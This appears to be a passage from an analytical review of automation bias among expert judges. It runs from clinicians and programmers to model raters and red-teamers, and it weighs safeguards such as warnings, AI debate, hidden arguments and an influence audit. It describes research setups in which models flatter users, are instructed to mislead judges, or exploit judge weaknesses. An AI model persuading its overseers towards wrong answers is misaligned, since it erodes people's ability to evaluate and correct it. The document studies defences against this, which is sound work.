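The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions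 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The same is true of a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The gap was presumably larger on the three cases with errors in the recommendations,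 since the other three recommendations were sound.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then answer again after reading an AI tool's answer and its sources. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the tool was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

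Other specialists gave up right answers less often. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* did so in only 14% of such cases. However, when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. This looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than skill at telling good advice from bad. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, and wrong AI advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. We can't rank these professions by their rates, because the tasks, tools and ways of counting differed.

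The evidence on experience within a profession is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But *AISIM*, a study of an imaging tool, found no significant difference between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and qualified radiologists when the tool's top three suggestions were all wrong. Expertise probably gives some protection, but much less than an organisation would want if the expert is its final safeguard.

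### Do experts know when advice has swayed them?

Whether experts are better protected is much less clear, because researchers who study them have mostly measured accuracy, trust or confidence. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They seem to have sensed a problem without acting on it.

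An older experiment addresses the question more directly, though it did not involve AI. As Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The listed price influenced both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this difference, because if people explain their judgments by looking for plausible causes, an expert can find more of them.

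Some doctors show a similar confidence about AI. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a trainee general practitioner in Germany said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Some trainees thought that younger or less experienced physicians might be more susceptible. Only three explicitly described a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced themselves. The study relied on interviews and did not test the trainees, so the others may have been right about themselves.

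### Answers that someone can check

Experts should do best when they can check an answer against something other than the argument for it. A programmer can run code, for example, but one who only reads it may do little better than a layperson judging an essay.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, could judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither general programming experience nor skill in Python predicted their accuracy.

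Explanations did not help either. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with a precise comment and more confident than with no comment. In the most lopsided example, only 10% of programmers spotted the faulty assertion about a function that listed the numbers two lists have in common. Testing the function on a list that contained one of those numbers twice would have exposed the mistake.

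Sources can also give false reassurance. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the sources supported the tool's answer. When the tool was wrong and the physician thought at least one source supported its answer, the physician gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no source seemed to support it, this happened in only 2 of 25. The researchers did not randomly assign these impressions, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, the tool had selected the evidence the physicians used to check its answer, so the check was only weakly independent.

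A legal experiment had better results. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues recruited 66 law students to review debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Some worked alone, while others saw AI recommendations with quotations from the case files. The software discarded any quotation it couldn't find in those files. Unlike the model in the open-access example, it could not show students an invented quotation, though it might select a misleading one. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that students working alone had avoided.

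The law students had several advantages over the programmers and physicians, including a checklist and narrow factual questions, such as whether a complaint gave the date of the last payment. We therefore can't attribute their better result to the verified quotations alone. A randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, provides stronger evidence that easy checking matters. Participants labelling data corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when each correction took extra effort.

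Moral, strategic and safety judgments often can't be checked against anything like a test or a case file. An executive who approves a model's release may learn years later that it was unsafe, or may never learn whether a different decision would have been better. Experts can be easy to influence in such cases. In an experiment Requarth describes, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a criminal sentence, and the number they rolled affected the sentence they chose.

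Requarth also points out that someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about different questions. A safety reviewer, for example, might dismiss a model's argument that a risk is small but adopt its list of risks to consider. Testing the individual claims would not reveal that influence. Requarth knows of no study that has followed scientists using AI in their own field to look for undetected shifts in their thinking. The project that found AI had an advantage over elite debaters doesn't provide this evidence, because it tested how well experts persuade, not how well they resist persuasion.

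### Time, stakes and repeated exposure

Extra time seems to help somewhat. Rosbach and colleagues put the pathologists under time pressure for half of the images. Under pressure, the pathologists gave the AI's number more weight, and when wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, the resulting error was larger. Wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, however. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, and those who accepted it spent 97. The extra time may not be why they caught it, since people who suspect a mistake have a reason to keep looking.

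Higher stakes also help, at least when they are financial. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. Among people who could consult the AI, these incentives raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. People without the AI got about 27% right with or without the incentives.

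A ten-cent penalty is a poor substitute for the responsibility of approving a dangerous model, and a larger penalty might have a larger effect. But an overseer also has incentives to approve. She faces immediate consequences if she delays a release, while the harm from a wrong approval may never be traced back to her.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that using a model for a long time teaches people when to distrust it only if they learn the right answers. Psychology students had five short conversations with a model about science, logic and probability. In the first four, the model always argued for the right answer for some students and always for the wrong answer for others. In the last conversation, it always disagreed with the student.

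When students were not told the right answers between conversations, the model that had always been right persuaded 90% of them in the last conversation, and the model that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. The students had been unsure about that last question. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The model that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of students who received no feedback, compared with 21% of those who were told the right answer after each conversation.

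The researchers randomly assigned the feedback in that later experiment, so this is good evidence that exposure alone teaches people little. But conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, and someone who works with a model for months has many more chances to discover that it was wrong. An engineer whose tests fail after she accepts a model's code gets the kind of feedback that helped the students, while a reviewer of safety arguments may get none.

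### Red-teamers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether models influence red-teamers without their noticing. There are good reasons to expect red-teamers to resist such influence better than raters do. They look for failures, choose the questions and can repeat an attack many times. They also often have an objective test of success, because a model that provides instructions for a weapon has failed, however reasonable its explanation sounds. Tomaino found that people who argue back are harder to persuade, and red-teamers argue with models as part of their job.

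Suspicion doesn't necessarily improve judgment, though. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them choose again. AI models had actually written both, so the labels gave no information about which fix was better. Most participants ignored the labels, but there was some tendency to abandon a fix labelled as AI-written for one labelled as human-written.

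Red-teamers are probably most vulnerable when they have to judge a model's character. To decide whether a model is honest or has hidden aims, they often rely on what it writes about itself over a long conversation. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, who received feedback, could tell that the always-wrong model was often wrong. But they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. Red-teamers have more practice and better tools than these students, and some can compare a model's account with records of what it did. Without such records, they may be little better than the students at telling a mistake from a lie.

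The best-known evaluator to be convinced by a model is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing whether the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, produced discriminatory or hateful language. Nitasha Tiku reported in The Washington Post in June 2022 that Lemoine came to believe LaMDA was sentient after it talked to him about its rights and personhood. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told her. Google reviewed his evidence, rejected the claim, placed him on leave and later dismissed him.

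Lemoine's case shows that people who test a system professionally can still be convinced by it. He knew that the conversations had shaped his view and described them publicly, so his case doesn't measure unnoticed influence. Nobody can say what he would have believed without them, and his religious beliefs may have made him unusually receptive. Google said at the time that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else making such claims.

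### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls *automation bias*.

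This duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulated, such as toys. Because Article 14 concerns systems in use, it offers little protection to raters and red-teamers who work on a model before its release.

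The experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Warnings about biased autocomplete also failed. Even noticing the influence as it happens may not stop it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026), people reported more influence when an AI's argument drew on their personal information, but their rankings still moved, though some may have been content to follow the advice.

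Awareness is more useful when it concerns the specific answer being judged. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed, but only the traffic light indicated which recommendations to doubt.

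Article 14 leaves room for such cues because it makes providers responsible for the system's design as well as for what overseers know. It also has one stricter rule, which requires a check instead of a state of mind. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The check works best if the two people compare the faces themselves before either sees how confident the system was.

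## What protects a judge from influence?

The easiest safeguard is a one-line warning that takes a few seconds to read, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how well warnings work.

### Warnings

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a flattering chatbot. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their life with a version of GPT-4o told to take their side. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed in the banner that stayed above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships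 and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morality (by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations), their sense that it was objective (0.11 for both) and their willingness to use it again (0.15 and 0.11). But neither reliably changed how right people felt about their own behaviour, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

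Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection. An organisation that tested its warning by asking people how much they trusted the model would think the warning had worked. However, the evidence for a gap between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The explicit labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, and only the first is statistically significant. The confidence intervals for feeling right include a reduction of about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

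The experiment rules out a large benefit. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, after using a flattering chatbot than after using a disapproving one. Even if the ratings had a standard deviation of two points, which is large for such a scale, a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would be 0.4 points, less than half the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

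The labels also didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a factual warning doesn't change. People may also have assumed that the warning applied to someone else.

Reed Orchinik and David Rand had better results in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The model then usually argued against the participant's view, on housing policy in one study and on one of 15 political topics in the other. Across 3,208 people, the warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra protection.

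We can be confident that the warning worked, because the researchers assigned it at random, but less confident that it halved the effect. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, in which case the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

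In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian school students worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students who had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. They also rejected 37% of the right recommendations, compared with 19% in the control group, a significant difference. With so few students, the experiment would probably have missed any reduction in over-reliance smaller than about 25 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that such lessons fail. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also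 reports that a literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

These experiments differ in what people could fall back on when they trusted the model less. Someone who discounts a political argument still has the opinion she gave a few minutes earlier. A student who discounts a recommended answer still has to solve the puzzle, and someone who discounts a flattering chatbot has only her own side of the quarrel. This would explain why the political warning did best, but it can't be the whole explanation, because warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, where people also had earlier opinions to return to. The content of the warning may also matter. Orchinik and Rand described a motive to persuade, while Puppart and Aru mainly described how the technology works and makes mistakes. Nobody has separated these explanations by testing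 the same warnings on all of these tasks.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a message that an AI may have values of its own, and found that people who saw it relied on the AI less. But writers can rely less on an assistant's text and still absorb its opinions, as some did in the autocomplete experiments.

A warning does not make a rater a better judge if it only makes her more distrustful in general, so that she rejects more wrong answers but also as many additional right ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning made people more discerning, and they leave this to future work.

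### Opposing arguments

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A judge may not be able to spot a false claim, but the opposing model can point it out. The method depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

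Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Consultancy exaggerates the danger, though, because an ordinary model is often right more than half the time and isn't instructed to defend wrong answers.

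In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they could not read. The debaters and advisers were people, many from a university debate team, who had read the story and could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting an adviser. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the errors that followed a consultation.

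In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval. When other models judged the results, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This result is the best reason to take debate seriously, because training a model on human approval also tends to make it more persuasive.

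Debate looked less effective in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), where weaker models did all the judging. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it consistently beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the story experiments, any genuine quotation gave the judge new information, so those experiments probably overstate how much debate would help a rater who can already see the evidence.

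More recent experiments used claims about the real world. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate helped judges with mainstream views keep their right answers, which they abandoned in 9% of debates compared with 23% of consultancies. Debate's advantage among sceptics was under five points and could be chance.

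*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The table gives human judges' accuracy in all four experiments that included them.

| Experiment | Before or without help | After one adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
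| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

The result in the last row is less certain than the title suggests. The two groups began ten points apart, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may only reflect an unlucky start. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, and with groups of that size the final nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the results favoured debate in all four experiments.

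Combining judges' verdicts may help further. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

### When debate fails

Debate can fail because the honest side argues badly. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the errors after debates. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate was no better than a single adviser. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough either to deceive or to expose deception, and later models may well be.

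Replacing human judges with cheaper models is also risky. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without giving them a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. They also cite research in which models trained through debate learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In one 2026 experiment, however, debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

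*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides the most relevant negative result. Online workers checked the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers to users. For 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, one group saw two versions of its analysis, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This short debate neither helped nor harmed accuracy compared with working alone. The raters could search the web themselves, so the models could offer little information that the raters couldn't find on their own. Jain and colleagues also suggest that raters may have ignored the debate altogether.

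Debate also needs two answers worth arguing about. If both are wrong, the judge can only pick a wrong answer. On a moral question with no agreed answer, a debate can show the judge both cases, but we can't check whether it improved her verdict. Debate takes time too. Sessions in the Covid experiment averaged about 11 minutes, while Wen and colleagues allowed their readers three minutes per question.

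### Changing what raters see, and when

A simpler precaution is to have raters record a verdict before they read the argument, although the argument can still sway the verdict they give afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far pathologists moved from their own estimates towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5, because the estimate moved half of the way to the AI's figure. The average weight in the experiment was 0.51, and estimates moved towards the advice whether that made them better or worse.

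Developers could avoid the second judgment. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed a method in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with about 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

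When the AI was wrong, however, the method did 12 points worse than showing people the advice. Independence stops a person from being swayed by the AI, but it can't stop both from making the same mistake, and in this method their agreement settles the matter. Even when the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person sided with the AI slightly more often than not, presumably because many of these cases were hard. The method came out ahead because the AI was right 77% of the time. It gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so if those figures held elsewhere, the AI would need to be right at least 53% of the time:

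11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9) ≈ 0.53

Another option is to show raters only the answer, without the argument. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and maths problems. They recruited people who had finished high school and would understand an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

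| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Hiding the argument reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and of right answers by about 14, so people became less accurate overall. Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, yet their figures suggest people learned something from them. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so chance could explain even the 11-point difference between the last two rows.

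Hiding arguments from raters makes more sense when they can check an answer another way, such as by running code. Replacing human raters with a model would not remove the problem, since *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations also mislead AI models that judge answers about images.

Developers can also show judges the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI assistance. When raters saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, their accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69% to 73%. They did better when the fact-checker had judged a sentence correctly and no worse when it had judged it wrongly. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict improved even more when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters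 when it was wrong, even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that the material could mislead them.

In a later round, the raters had become much better at working alone, and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now lowered their accuracy overall. Developers who give raters assistance therefore have to keep testing it as the raters gain experience.

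Models can also write critiques of an answer. These give raters the opposing case without a full debate, but a critique is itself a persuasive text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

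Finally, developers can mix in questions with known answers to measure how often raters accept wrong answers and to give them feedback. Feedback helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment to distrust a model that was always wrong, but there is no good evidence yet that it protects raters on questions whose answers nobody knows. The wrong answers that developers plant also need arguments as good as those the model normally writes, because mistakes that are easy to spot will catch careless raters but not those whom a good argument would persuade.

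### An audit that does not rely on awareness

A developer can measure influence without relying on raters to notice it. For each test question, a model writes one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The developer randomly assigns each rater one of the arguments to read, and a third group sees both answers with no argument. The developer then compares the groups' choices to find the influence gap.

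Suppose each group gives 200 ratings. These numbers are invented.

| Argument shown | Raters who choose the right answer |
|---|---|
| For the right answer | 66% |
| None | 55% |
| For the wrong answer | 42% |

With no argument, 55% of raters chose the right answer. The argument for the right answer raised that share by 11 percentage points, to 66%, and the argument for the wrong answer lowered it by 13 points, to 42%. The influence gap between the two is 24 points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. The gap is calculated from raters' choices, so it would be the same even if every rater sincerely denied being influenced.

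Consultancy experiments already have nearly this structure. We can calculate from Rahman and colleagues' published breakdown that judges gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and in about 37% when the adviser argued against it. Both sets of judges had been right about 61% of the time beforehand. The 47-point gap shows that the adviser strongly influenced the judges, although overall accuracy fell only slightly. No one appears to have published an audit of this kind on the raters who help train a leading model.

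The audit should take fairly little work, since 600 ratings are only 2% of a project with 30,000. The developer can spread them over 200 questions, with a different rater for each version, so that no single question has too much effect on the result. The arguments should come from the model under development, because using an older model's arguments could make the measured gap too small. The developer should keep these ratings out of the training data, where they would reward some deliberately wrong answers, and should tell raters in advance that some answers will be deliberately wrong. Results for any one rater will be too noisy to interpret, and the audit will miss any slant that both arguments share.

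The same audit can test other safeguards if the developer measures the pull of right and wrong arguments separately. Suppose a warning reduces the pull of right arguments from 11 points to 6 and the pull of wrong ones from 13 to 7. The gap falls from 24 points to 13, but raters also learn less from right arguments. If showing raters the original sources instead leaves the pull of right arguments at 11 points and cuts the pull of wrong ones to 3, the gap is 14 points. That is slightly larger than with the warning, but the sources are the better safeguard because they reduce only the pull of wrong arguments.
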